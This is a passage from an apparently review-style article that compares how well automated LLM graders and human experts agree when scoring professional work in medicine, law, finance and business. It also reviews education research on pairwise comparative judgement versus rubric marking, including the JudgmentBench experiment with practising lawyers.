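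The last column also overstates the models' agreement with physicians, because it shows the best of the three models, picked after the results were known. On the long diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed on only 28% to 30%. No model scored consistently above or below the physicians. The average score Claude gave was 17 points below the physicians' on the diagnostic puzzles (71% against 88%) and 4 points above theirs on the emergency cases. A team that checks a grader on one clinical task should therefore check it again on the next, even with the same model and the same kind of rubric.

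Light retraining on a few physician-scored cases closed much of the gap. Buckley and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, and trained it on between two and 46 cases per task. Agreement rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the diagnostic puzzles, it rose from 82% to 92%, the same as agreement between physicians. On the long diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised it from 46% to 61%, still below both the physicians and Gemini. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead was unreliable, and on the teaching cases it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

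On the emergency cases, raw agreement rose with training while kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, so raw agreement overstates the benefit on at least those cases. Still, the overall result suggests that the physicians were applying standards that their rubrics did not spell out, such as how much partial credit to give, and that a model can learn these from examples. The model learns the standards of one panel. Buckley and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a hospital could retrain the grader on scores from its own physicians, but two hospitals could then get different verdicts on the same answer.

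### Law

Akyürek and colleagues tested the graders for *PRBench*, their legal and financial benchmark, on 101 tasks. Two experts and three models each marked every criterion for answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. The models' kappa with the experts, averaged over the two experts, was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

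The two better graders agree with an expert slightly more than the other expert does when agreement is measured by kappa. The order reverses for macro F1, which is 0.813 between the experts and about 0.80 for the two models. Neither difference is large enough to matter. The test has about 3,500 pairs of marks, based on around 18 criteria per task and two answers to each task. If these pairs were independent, a kappa would have a standard error of roughly 0.013, nearly the size of the gap in kappa. The actual error is larger because marks on the same answer tend to be correlated. The drop to Claude Haiku 4.5 is several times bigger, so the choice of model matters more here than the difference between a good model and an expert. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

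Chen and colleagues found almost the same figures for Chinese law. Their grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of marks on average, with a kappa of 0.589. The kappa between the *PRBench* experts was also 0.589, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, rubrics and legal systems. One would need to know how well Chinese lawyers agree with each other on the same criteria to judge whether 0.589 is good for a grader of Chinese legal answers.

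Agreement is lower when lawyers grade whole answers without a detailed scheme. *SoK* describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The expected correlation with a noisy reference is at most the square root of its reliability, so even a perfect grader would correlate at about 0.76 with one professor but 0.98 with the average. Studies that use a single expert are therefore not comparable with studies that use a panel's average, unless one corrects for the difference in reliability.

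In the German law benchmark *BenGER*, the highest and lowest scores that blind reviewers gave the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points on a 100-point scale. Nagl and colleagues found that their main grader agreed with people most on dimensions with structured criteria and least on presentation and form. Its scores for the correctness of the legal result had a correlation with human scores of 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by models. The 0.62 figure is the relevant one for training, where every answer comes from a model.

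An average can also hide a disagreement about the rules. Akarajaradwong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three trained examiners and 26 models the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, along with the official grading regulation and a model answer. The regulation settled how to grade ten of the answers, and all 29 raters gave these similar scores. It doesn't cover the other five, which reached the correct result without citing the decisive statute. Two examiners gave these five answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

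The regulation left a gap, and nearly all the models filled it leniently. Of the 26, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three scored in between, and only one came close to the strict examiner. Akarajaradwong points out that someone who picks a grader for its agreement with the panel will get the majority's reading. The high agreement figure will not show that a qualified examiner reads the rule differently. Fifteen answers are a small sample, but this problem doesn't depend on sample size.

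### Finance and business

In finance, *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks done on a computer, reports a much larger gap between models and people. Human graders who applied its rubric had a correlation of 0.986 with each other and 0.965 with a lead expert. The automated grader's correlation with expert scores was 0.627 with the rubric and 0.204 without it. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance in common, which is 97% between the human graders and 39% between the experts and the automated grader using the rubric.

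The improvement from 0.204 to 0.627 probably overstates what a rubric adds. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the version without a rubric, so a better prompt might have narrowed the difference. The shortfall against the human graders is more informative, and it matches Buckley and colleagues' data, where the models did worst relative to physicians on the tasks where physicians agreed most. The remaining human disagreements in *FrontierFinance* were about whether a spreadsheet model was built so that a colleague could check, maintain and rely on it, and rarely about whether a number was right.

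*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 615 questions from business school cases. A model turned the instructor's solution to each question into a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model, marked the answers against it. To check the results, three annotators with experience of grading business cases each wrote their own rubric for a question and scored the answer by it before seeing the automated rubric and score.

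The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the annotators' scores and were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. They fell within ten points of an annotator's score in 40% of comparisons, while two annotators' scores were that close in 46.7%. These figures come from only ten answers. With three annotators, there are 30 comparisons of each kind, so the two percentages represent 12 and 14 comparisons. Patel and colleagues claim only that the grader points in the same direction as expert judgement, which is about as much as ten answers can support.

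The annotators' own disagreement may be the more useful finding. Their rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6 criteria. On one answer, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. After seeing the automated scores, the annotators called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the automated score or judged it equivalent to their own. This approval is hard to interpret because they had also read the grader's reasoning, and a fluent explanation can make a score seem better than it is.

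### Office work and pairwise grading

Unlike the other benchmarks, *GDPval* uses an automated grader that compares two pieces of work instead of marking one against a rubric. It therefore provides evidence on models as judges of pairs but not on automated rubric grading. Its tasks are also much bigger, taking a professional seven hours on average. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, such as a model's and a human professional's, and needed more than an hour for each comparison.

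Patwardhan and colleagues built the grader on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% agreement between experts. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, the grader's margin was about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

The grader agreed with experts less often when it judged work by the more capable OpenAI models. This is partly because good work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, and experts also agreed with each other less about stronger models. But difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the grader came closest to expert-expert agreement on models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, which the experts rated highest. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. If that also explains this result, the grader is weakest at comparing OpenAI's own new models, which is where OpenAI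 would most want to use it.

Buckley and colleagues found no systematic sign of the same bias in their three frontier models on the four tasks they could test. Perhaps a model has less room to favour its own style when it grades against a rubric than when it chooses freely between two documents. This is a guess, because the tasks and models also differed.

Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader often could not grade them or was likely to grade them badly. The grader has no internet access, runs only Python code, lacks some fonts and handles sounds other than speech poorly. Counting the excluded tasks at 50% agreement would lower the 65.7% average by less than a percentage point, but the exclusions matter more to anyone whose work resembles those tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as the main graders and describe the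 automated grader as a proxy.

### Separate items or one overall judgement

Several teams have asked whether graders do better with many small yes-or-no questions or one judgement of the whole answer. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues at Google, 2025) compared precise yes-or-no items with rating scales for answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The yes-or-no items produced higher agreement among experts, among non-experts and in automated grading, and took about half as long.

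Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in RubricsTree, a tree of more than 100 yes-or-no health criteria. For each question, a model selects only the branches that apply, so that an answer about sleep doesn't lose points on medication criteria. Its agreement with a panel of six experts reached a kappa of 0.787 and an intraclass correlation of 0.876. A grader that scored answers by general principles, previously tried out in a large user study, reached 0.431 and 0.291.

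The improvement was uneven. Kappa was a perfect 1.000 for questions about a user's own health data, where an item might be whether the answer cites the right number, but 0.657 for explanations. RubricsTree changes the criteria, their weights and how they are selected together, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Without a figure for agreement among the six experts, it's also unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to the model.

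Evidence from the research organisation RAND suggests the opposite. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five grading methods with five models on four benchmarks that experts had scored. A single rubric was the best method by a clear margin, reducing scoring error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the judgement into separate criteria and automatically optimising the prompt both did consistently worse than simpler methods. In several cases the single rubric was at least as accurate as human graders, who were not experts, and cost less than a thousandth as much.

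These results may conflict less than they seem to. Mallinar and colleagues measured whether raters agree with each other, while Dev and colleagues measured how far a final score was from the expert's. Small questions are easier to answer consistently, but a formula then has to combine the answers into a score, and it may weight them differently than an expert would. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because they report a high intraclass correlation for scores of whole answers. But their experts had spent a long time refining the tree on 4,000 real questions, which few teams can do. With an ordinary rubric, it seems worth trying both methods on a sample that experts have scored.

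### Whether the rubric is the right one

Nearly all these studies use a fixed rubric and test whether a model applies it as professionals do. A grader can pass that test even if the rubric leaves out what professionals care about most, because the professionals in the study have to apply the same incomplete rubric. In the two-memo example, a lawyer and a model would probably agree on all five criteria for both memos, and both would then give the higher score to the memo with the fatal mistake.

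Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert review each *PRBench* rubric. The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which leaves roughly one disputed criterion per task. This review is a useful check on the listed criteria but a weaker check for missing ones, because a reviewer can approve every item without noticing that none of them mentions the emailed notice.

There is some direct evidence that rubrics miss things. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 the text of clinical cases a little at a time and scored its answers with their retrained grader. On all four of the long diagnostic cases in this experiment, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points after 50 tokens (about 40 words), when it had hardly any information about the patient. A physician would not normally accept a diagnosis based on so little, and Buckley and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may reward good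 guesses over clinical reasoning. Better agreement between the grader and physicians wouldn't fix this, because the problem is what the rubrics award points for.

In their study of Google's search summaries, Agnoli and colleagues also estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Whether a summary's statements had support was unrelated to its accuracy on the HealthBench rubrics. Physicians wrote those rubrics for chatbot conversations, so they had little reason to include a criterion about citations. But a physician who followed the links would surely care whether the pages supported the summary. Patel and colleagues note the same limit in their benchmark, where the grader checks the listed points but does not look for false or unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer.

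The problem is even worse in law, because a good answer may reach a different conclusion from the one the rubric's author expected. Grading with a rubric that lists only one path to one result could produce excellent agreement on ordinary answers and still fail a student who found a better argument. German examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and well argued, and must not penalise a student again for later steps that follow consistently from an earlier mistake. According to *SoK*, nobody has yet tested automated graders on either requirement.

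To test the rubric as well as the grader, a study would need experts to judge whole answers without seeing the rubric, and a model to score the same answers with it. Patel and colleagues came closest to this design, with ten answers. The larger studies each lack one part of it. In *GDPval*, experts judge freely, but the automated grader doesn't use a rubric. *HealthBench* and *PRBench* have rubric graders but compare them only with experts marking the same criteria.

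## Studies of human markers: choosing between works and scoring by criteria

Exam boards faced the choice between comparing works and scoring them by criteria long before AI developers did. Education researchers have compared the two methods using human judges for both, so their studies show the effect of the method separately from any difference between human and model judges.

### The claim that people compare better than they rate

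Comparative judgement, as education researchers call pairwise comparison, goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to place things such as handwriting samples on a scale using only choices between them. He started from the fact that a person who judges the same pair twice doesn't always choose the same way. Each sample therefore makes an impression that varies between occasions, and its place on the scale is its most common impression. The distance between two samples is

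$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the two impressions, $r$ is their correlation, and $x_{12}$ is the value on the normal curve that matches the share of judgements favouring the first sample. If the impressions are uncorrelated and both have a spread of one unit, the distance is $\sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$. With seven judgements out of ten for the first sample, $x_{12}$ is 0.52 and the distance is 0.74. This simple version is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, and Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling".

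Later writers, including Yang and colleagues, often credit Thurstone with observing that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one. His 1927 paper explains how to turn choices into a scale, but it doesn't test choices against ratings. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that advocates rarely support the claim with anything except Thurstone and another psychologist, Donald Laming. Laming did argue that all judgements are comparisons, but he added that they are "little better than ordinal". He concluded that exams should stick to questions with objectively markable answers, which doesn't support comparing essays. Kelly and colleagues think better evidence probably exists in other fields, but nobody has brought it together.

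Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, proposed in 2004 that comparing works could replace marking them. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, summarise his argument that adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to make marks more reliable but less valid, so judging the whole work is sometimes better. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, adds that marking is only about two centuries old and that people who use exam results expect them to reflect this kind of overall judgement.

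Comparison also removes differences in severity. If marker $j$ has severity $c_j$ and gives work $i$ the mark $q_i - c_j$, then the difference between two works is

$$(q_1 - c_j) - (q_2 - c_j) = q_1 - q_2.$$

A harsh marker and a lenient one who differ only in severity would choose the same winner when comparing two works. Statisticians can also correct scores for severity by estimating how harsh each marker is and adjusting the marks.

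### The case for written criteria

Yang and colleagues draw on a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby to set out the case for rubrics. A rubric directs every marker to the same features, which makes marks more consistent. It also documents the basis for each score, so a student can see why they lost marks and can appeal. Pollitt answers that comparison also leaves a record, and that an exam board can send a disputed work out for more comparisons. But Kelly and colleagues point out that more comparisons don't show whether the judges used appropriate criteria.

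The best-known objection to rubrics comes from Sadler, who argued in 2009 that criteria fixed in advance cannot fully capture quality. Experienced assessors notice strengths and faults that the criteria omit, such as the emailed notice in the two-memo example. The listed features may also depend on each other, so adding up their scores may misrepresent the work as a whole.

Human markers partly avoid this problem by applying the rubric loosely. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which examiners thought aloud as they marked geography papers. Some reconsidered their original marks when the total didn't match their sense of the work's quality. This makes the marks less independent, but it can also prevent a poor rubric from giving a good answer too low a mark. An automated grader that marks each criterion in a separate call has no access to the total, so it can't make this correction.

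### Essays judged both ways

Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, collected both comparative judgements and rubric scores for answers to two essay prompts. The scores from comparisons matched the rubric scores about as well as two professional scorers would be expected to match each other. They also correlated slightly more strongly than the rubric scores with a multiple-choice writing test. This is some independent evidence of validity, though such a test covers only part of what makes an essay good.

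Whether comparison saves time depends on how reliable a single rubric score is. A comparison took 94 seconds on average and a rubric score took 119, but Steedle and Ferrara needed about nine comparisons per essay to get a reliability above 0.80. Even if each comparison counts for both of its essays, that is 9 × 94 / 2, or 423 seconds per essay, which is enough time for three or four rubric scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of those scores would also reach 0.80 if a single score had a reliability of about 0.53.

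Rubrics did at least as well as comparative judgement in *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment* (Sims, Cox and colleagues, 2020). Eight novice and eight experienced raters judged 60 essays by learners of English, using both methods. Reliability was 0.97 for the rubric and 0.92 for comparison, and the correlations with earlier ratings of the same essays were 0.95 and 0.93. The rubric scores had an advantage because many-facet Rasch modelling (the MFRM of the title) adjusted them for each rater's severity. The earlier ratings also came from a rubric, so the correlations slightly favour the rubric. Sims and colleagues conclude that comparison can be as reliable and may be more practical, but doesn't suit every context.

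A study by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, also found no method clearly better. In *Rank ordering versus marking*, Holmes, Black and Morin took 60 student answers to each of three history questions. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners marked answers with a mark scheme, put them in rank order and compared pairs online. All three methods produced very similar orders. Individual examiners came no closer to the principal examiner's order by ranking the answers than by marking them. Pairwise comparison could not be tested this way because it pools all the examiners' choices into a single order.

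This pooling may account for much of comparison's good reputation. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) studied English essays that examiners had both compared and marked several times, and tested how well each set of scores predicted the students' results on other assessments. Marks predicted better when several markers contributed, and better still after statistical scaling. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the number of judgements per essay and the model that combines them can explain any advantage of comparison. If so, a study that tests 20 comparisons per essay against a single mark mostly measures the effect of extra data.

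### How many comparisons a work needs

The usual measure of reliability for comparisons is scale separation reliability,

$$SSR = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2},$$

where $SD^2$ is the variance of the works' estimated scores and $MSE$ is the average squared standard error of those scores. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the reliability is 0.80. Split-halves reliability is more direct. It divides the judges into two random groups, computes scores from each group separately and correlates them.

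Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated scale separation reliability and split-half reliability from the raw data of 101 judging sessions, three-quarters of them in education. The medians were 0.91 and 0.79 respectively. Much of the gap arises because the scores in each half are based on only half the data, and correcting for this with the Spearman-Brown formula raises 0.79 to 0.88.

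Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are works. Each comparison involves two works, so every work appears in 20. With that many comparisons, scale separation is usually at least 0.80 and split-halves reliability at least 0.70. They cite an earlier meta-analysis of 49 education assessments, in which each work needed 10 to 14 appearances for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

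A single choice therefore gives little information about a work. If 20 appearances give a reliability of 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.17 for one. A single law professor's mark in the 1968 study had a reliability of 0.58, which a work would need about seven appearances to match. This comparison is rough because the works and judges differed.

More comparisons don't always make results more reliable. Across Kinnear and colleagues' sessions that didn't choose pairs adaptively, the number of appearances explained only 28% of the variation in scale separation. In three of their sessions, members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.80 despite more than 100 appearances per product, because people like different foods. Thurstone had warned that his method assumes a group that is not "split in some curious way with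 prejudices" about particular features.

### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Some of the highest published reliabilities come from adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to choose the next pair of works. It mostly pairs works with similar scores, because comparing a very good essay with a very bad one adds little information. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97.

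*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) examines the objection that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient. A work that wins its first few comparisons by luck moves up the scale and is then compared mostly with other highly placed works, so it may never be compared with the ordinary works that would expose the error. The estimated scores spread out, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 in adaptive sessions and 0.85 in non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of comparisons. Better-chosen pairs could explain some of that difference, but simulations have confirmed the inflation, and many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing.

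For the geography essays, Holmes and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.63 between the comparison scores and the original marks. If the comparison scores did have a reliability of 0.97, and both methods measured the same quality, the marks would have a reliability of only 0.63² / 0.97, or 0.41. Holmes and colleagues note that 0.63 is close to the usual agreement between two markers of long answers, so unreliable marks may partly explain the low correlation. But the 0.97 may also be too high, or the judges may have valued things that the mark scheme left out.

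In reply, supporters of adaptive pairing have changed the algorithm. Kimbell, of Goldsmiths, University of London, describes one modified version. These changes tend to require more comparisons, which offsets some of the savings adaptive pairing was meant to provide. A team that wants to avoid the dispute can pair works at random and still expect a reliability of around 0.85.

### Experts judging paintings both ways

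*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing rather than scoring. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting took part, five for each of three categories of 50 paintings. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, giving 3,750 ratings in all. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per category on the same dimensions, making 45,900 choices.

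Agreement was higher for comparisons than for ratings, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 on a scale from 0 (no agreement between several rankings) to 1 (perfect agreement). Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension. The exception was brush technique in figure painting, where ratings were negligibly higher. The advantage of comparisons tended to be larger on more subjective dimensions such as artistic conception, as Pollitt and Sadler would expect.

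This result is open to Benton and Gallacher's objection, because each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons on a dimension but received only one rating. Zhao and colleagues also ran a fairer test by converting each expert's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Agreement between experts, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.373 for real choices and 0.306 for converted ratings, and real choices led in 12 of the 15 combinations. So comparison kept an advantage even when the number of judgements was equal. The five-point scale may explain some of this advantage, since two paintings rated 4 count as a tie even if the expert would have preferred one. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

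The extra agreement from comparing took much more time, about 108 hours in total across the experts, against about 7 for rating. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons. For ratings, three experts reached 0.910 with their panel. At the average pace, three experts would need under an hour and a half combined to rate everything, while one expert would need about seven hours to compare. The three raters have an advantage here because they make up more of the panel, and fewer comparisons might have been enough. Still, anyone with a fixed amount of expert time should consider collecting ratings from more experts.

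Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of judgement, using comparisons for the order and ratings for the scale. They chose three to six anchor paintings for each category and dimension, on whose ratings the experts closely agreed. They then estimated quality with Elo, the rating system from chess, which updates a painting's score $q_i$ after every comparison:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + K(o_{ij} - E_{ij}).$$

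Here $o_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $E_{ij}$ is the result the current scores predict. With $K = 32$, a win over an equally rated painting adds 16 points. After each pass through the data, every anchor moves 15% of the way to the value that matches its expert rating, so an anchor at 1,700 with a target of 1,500 drops to 1,670. Finally, the formula $1 + 4\sigma(aq_i + b)$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the anchors, converts the scores to the 1-to-5 scale.

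A Bradley-Terry model with ties, fitted with the same anchors, gave almost the same order, and its scores differed by 0.16 points on average, so the choice of formula matters little. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, because both calculations used the same experts' judgements.

### From exam scripts to training data

The high reliabilities in these studies are for scores that combine many comparisons of each work. Preference data for AI training usually has far fewer comparisons per answer, so agreement on individual choices, such as the kappa of 0.373 for the paintings, is a better guide to the quality of one label. At roughly $16 per attorney judgement, ten comparisons would cost about $160 per memo. A reward model can be trained on noisier labels because it learns from thousands of pairs.

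Judges can agree with each other and still apply the wrong standard. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which school students and teachers separately compared reports on a chemistry experiment. Reliability was 0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers, but the students favoured factual recall and the teachers scientific explanation. A developer could not tell from the reliability figures which group to trust.

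The idea of anchors should transfer more easily. A law firm could have several lawyers rate a handful of memos, keep the memos whose ratings they agree on, and use those to set a pass mark on a preference-based scale. The firm would need a pass mark to decide whether a model is good enough to use, though training a model doesn't require one.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the approach in training. They had an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, compare unlabelled paintings and converted its choices to scores. They then trained the same model to rate paintings in the same order as those scores. Its rank correlation with the combined expert scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709. Training on its own direct ratings raised the correlation only to 0.557. The combined expert scores take their order from comparisons, which favours a model trained on comparisons. The model's correlation with the experts' average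 ratings was only 0.621, though still higher than with the alternative methods.

Comparison may have less of an advantage for longer work, because a judge can see two paintings at once but has to remember the first memo while reading the second. Kelly and colleagues cite a warning that judges of long texts may fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. This could easily happen with professional work, since the experts in *GDPval* needed more than an hour per comparison.

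Fluency could also mislead judges of AI answers, whether they choose between answers or score them by criteria, because language models write fluently even when they are wrong. Students who write fluently about a topic often understand it, so a marker who relies partly on fluency will still put many exam essays in roughly the right order.

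## A controlled experiment with practising lawyers

Most studies that compare choosing between pieces of work with scoring them use students' essays. *JudgmentBench* (Yang and colleagues, released in May 2026 and revised up to November) makes this comparison on legal work written by a language model. Lawyers and models each judge the work both ways.

### How the experiment worked

Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied 30 tasks from its private BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. One task asks for a memo to a company's top lawyer on how a merger treats employees' share awards, and another asks for an outline of a reply brief. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Answers earn points for substance, structure and style, and lose them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

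Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each answer, the prompt set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". That level is the study's reference standard. Yang and colleagues also considered varying the size of the model or how long it could think. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed the options and found that the prompted differences realistically reflected how junior lawyers' work varies.

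Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years in practice. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three by the rubric or chose the better one in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers switched methods from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task and no rubric score could influence a later choice. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices, from about 17 lawyers per task for each method.

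Two of the three organisations behind the study, Snorkel AI and Harvey, have a commercial interest in the subject. Snorkel, which sells expert data to AI developers, supported the project and recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers, typically paying them $100 to $150 an hour. The other 11 took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. A finding that lawyers' choices are valuable suits Snorkel, although it could presumably sell expert rubrics too. Harvey probably has the opposite interest, because the rubrics that did badly were its own. Stanford researchers worked with both companies, and the data are public, so others can check the analysis.

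### All four cells

The simplest measure in the study is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge chose the output from the higher level or that output got the higher rubric score. Tied rubric scores count as half a win, so guessing at random would give 0.5.

| Judge | Choosing between two outputs | Scoring by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
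| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

Yang and colleagues tested eight automated graders, and all of them did better by comparison than by rubric. Their win rates for comparison ranged from 0.599 for GPT-5.4 to 0.890 for Claude Opus 4.8. The lawyers' own advantage from comparing was 0.127 (95% confidence interval 0.067 to 0.186), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

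Lawyers' choices beat GPT-5.4's rubric scores by 0.242. Part of this gap comes from the form of judgement (choosing rather than scoring against a rubric) and part from the judge (lawyers rather than the model). Using the lawyers' rubric scores as the intermediate step, form accounts for 0.127 and the judge for 0.115. Using GPT-5.4's choices instead, form accounts for 0.172 and the judge for 0.070. Form therefore explains about 50% to 70% of the gap. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, the model's choices beat the lawyers' by 0.221, so form accounts for more than the whole gap when the model's choices are the intermediate step.

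The difference in form combines two changes, because the judges who compared outputs also worked without a rubric. In no condition did a judge give one output an overall mark without criteria, or compare two outputs using the rubric. Either condition would help show whether lawyers did better because comparing is easier than scoring or because the rubrics left out things they noticed. Yang and colleagues propose both explanations and say that their design can't fully decide between them. The missing conditions might matter a good deal, since *SoK* cites a study of US law exams in which an automated grader that compared answers using the rubric did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

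A high win rate also doesn't imply agreement with lawyers. Claude Opus 4.8 recovers the prompted levels far better than the lawyers do, so it often disagrees with them. Perhaps it is good at recognising what another Claude model writes when asked for excellence, but that can explain at most part of the result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 0.820.

Yang and colleagues measured directly how well GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the lawyers. For each task, they ranked the three levels once from the lawyers' pooled judgements and once from the model's, then correlated the two rankings. GPT-5.4's average rank correlation with the lawyers was 0.375 when both made comparisons and 0.200 when both used the rubric. GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.611 and 0.242. The lawyers' pooled choices put the levels in nearly the intended order on most tasks, while GPT-5.4's rubric scores had an average correlation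 of −0.250 with that order. GPT-5.4's rubric grading must therefore have ranked the levels quite differently from the lawyers' preferences on many tasks. This is a worse result for automated rubric grading than the 0.200 correlation with lawyers who used the same rubric.

How well lawyers agree on a single pair is unknown, because two lawyers compared the same two texts only three times. Repeats were rare because Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions of each output, so that results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad draft. For rubric scores there were 206 overlaps, with a moderate inter-rater reliability of 0.442.

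Without that figure, one can't tell how many of the lawyers' departures from the prompted order were mistakes. Guha (2026) argues that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better, so the legal benchmark it introduces, LegalBench2, ranks responses by several experts' preferences. *JudgmentBench* counts every such disagreement as an error by one of the lawyers.

### Time per judgement

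The median time was 1.9 minutes to compare two outputs and 4.7 minutes to score one output with the rubric. Each task had three outputs, which make three pairs, so both methods needed three judgements per task and comparing took about 60% less time.

The saving shrinks as the number of outputs grows. At these speeds, comparing all 15 pairs of six outputs takes about 29 minutes, roughly the same as scoring the six outputs. A developer doesn't have to compare every pair, but with the ten comparisons per output that Kinnear and colleagues recommend for a reliable scale, each output would take 19 minutes, enough time for four rubric scores.

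The cost per judgement depends on the hourly rate used. In the November version, Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' 242 hours at $1,000 an hour, roughly what a client would pay, which comes to $79 per judgement. It would be $16 at $200 an hour, and $8 to $12 at the rates Snorkel paid.

### Why the rank correlations are so far apart

Snorkel's account of a talk on the study by Yang and colleagues leads with rank correlations of 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics, and adds that rubrics "barely beat chance". These correlations make comparison look nearly perfect and rubrics nearly useless. The win rates from the same judgements, 0.669 for comparison and 0.542 for rubrics, look much closer.

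The correlations are based on pooled judgements. For each task, Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the lawyers' choices to estimate one strength for each quality level, and averaged all the rubric scores at each level. They then computed Spearman's correlation between each resulting order of the three levels and the intended order, and averaged the correlations over the 30 tasks.

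Pooling makes a modest tendency look like near-certainty. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the chance that most of them favour it is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, 0.669^{k}\, 0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93.$$

The data come close to this. The pooled choices put good above intermediate on 93% of tasks, excellent above good on 83%, and excellent above intermediate on 97%, an average of 91%.

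The assumption of independence also seems fair. Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% ($0.669^2 + 0.331^2$) expected if each independently had a 66.9% chance of favouring one particular level.

The same calculation for a win rate of 54.2% gives a correct majority only about 64% of the time. The calculation is rougher for rubrics, because pooling them averages points instead of counting votes; the observed figure was 57%. Pooling therefore widened the gap from 13 percentage points between single judgements to 34 points.

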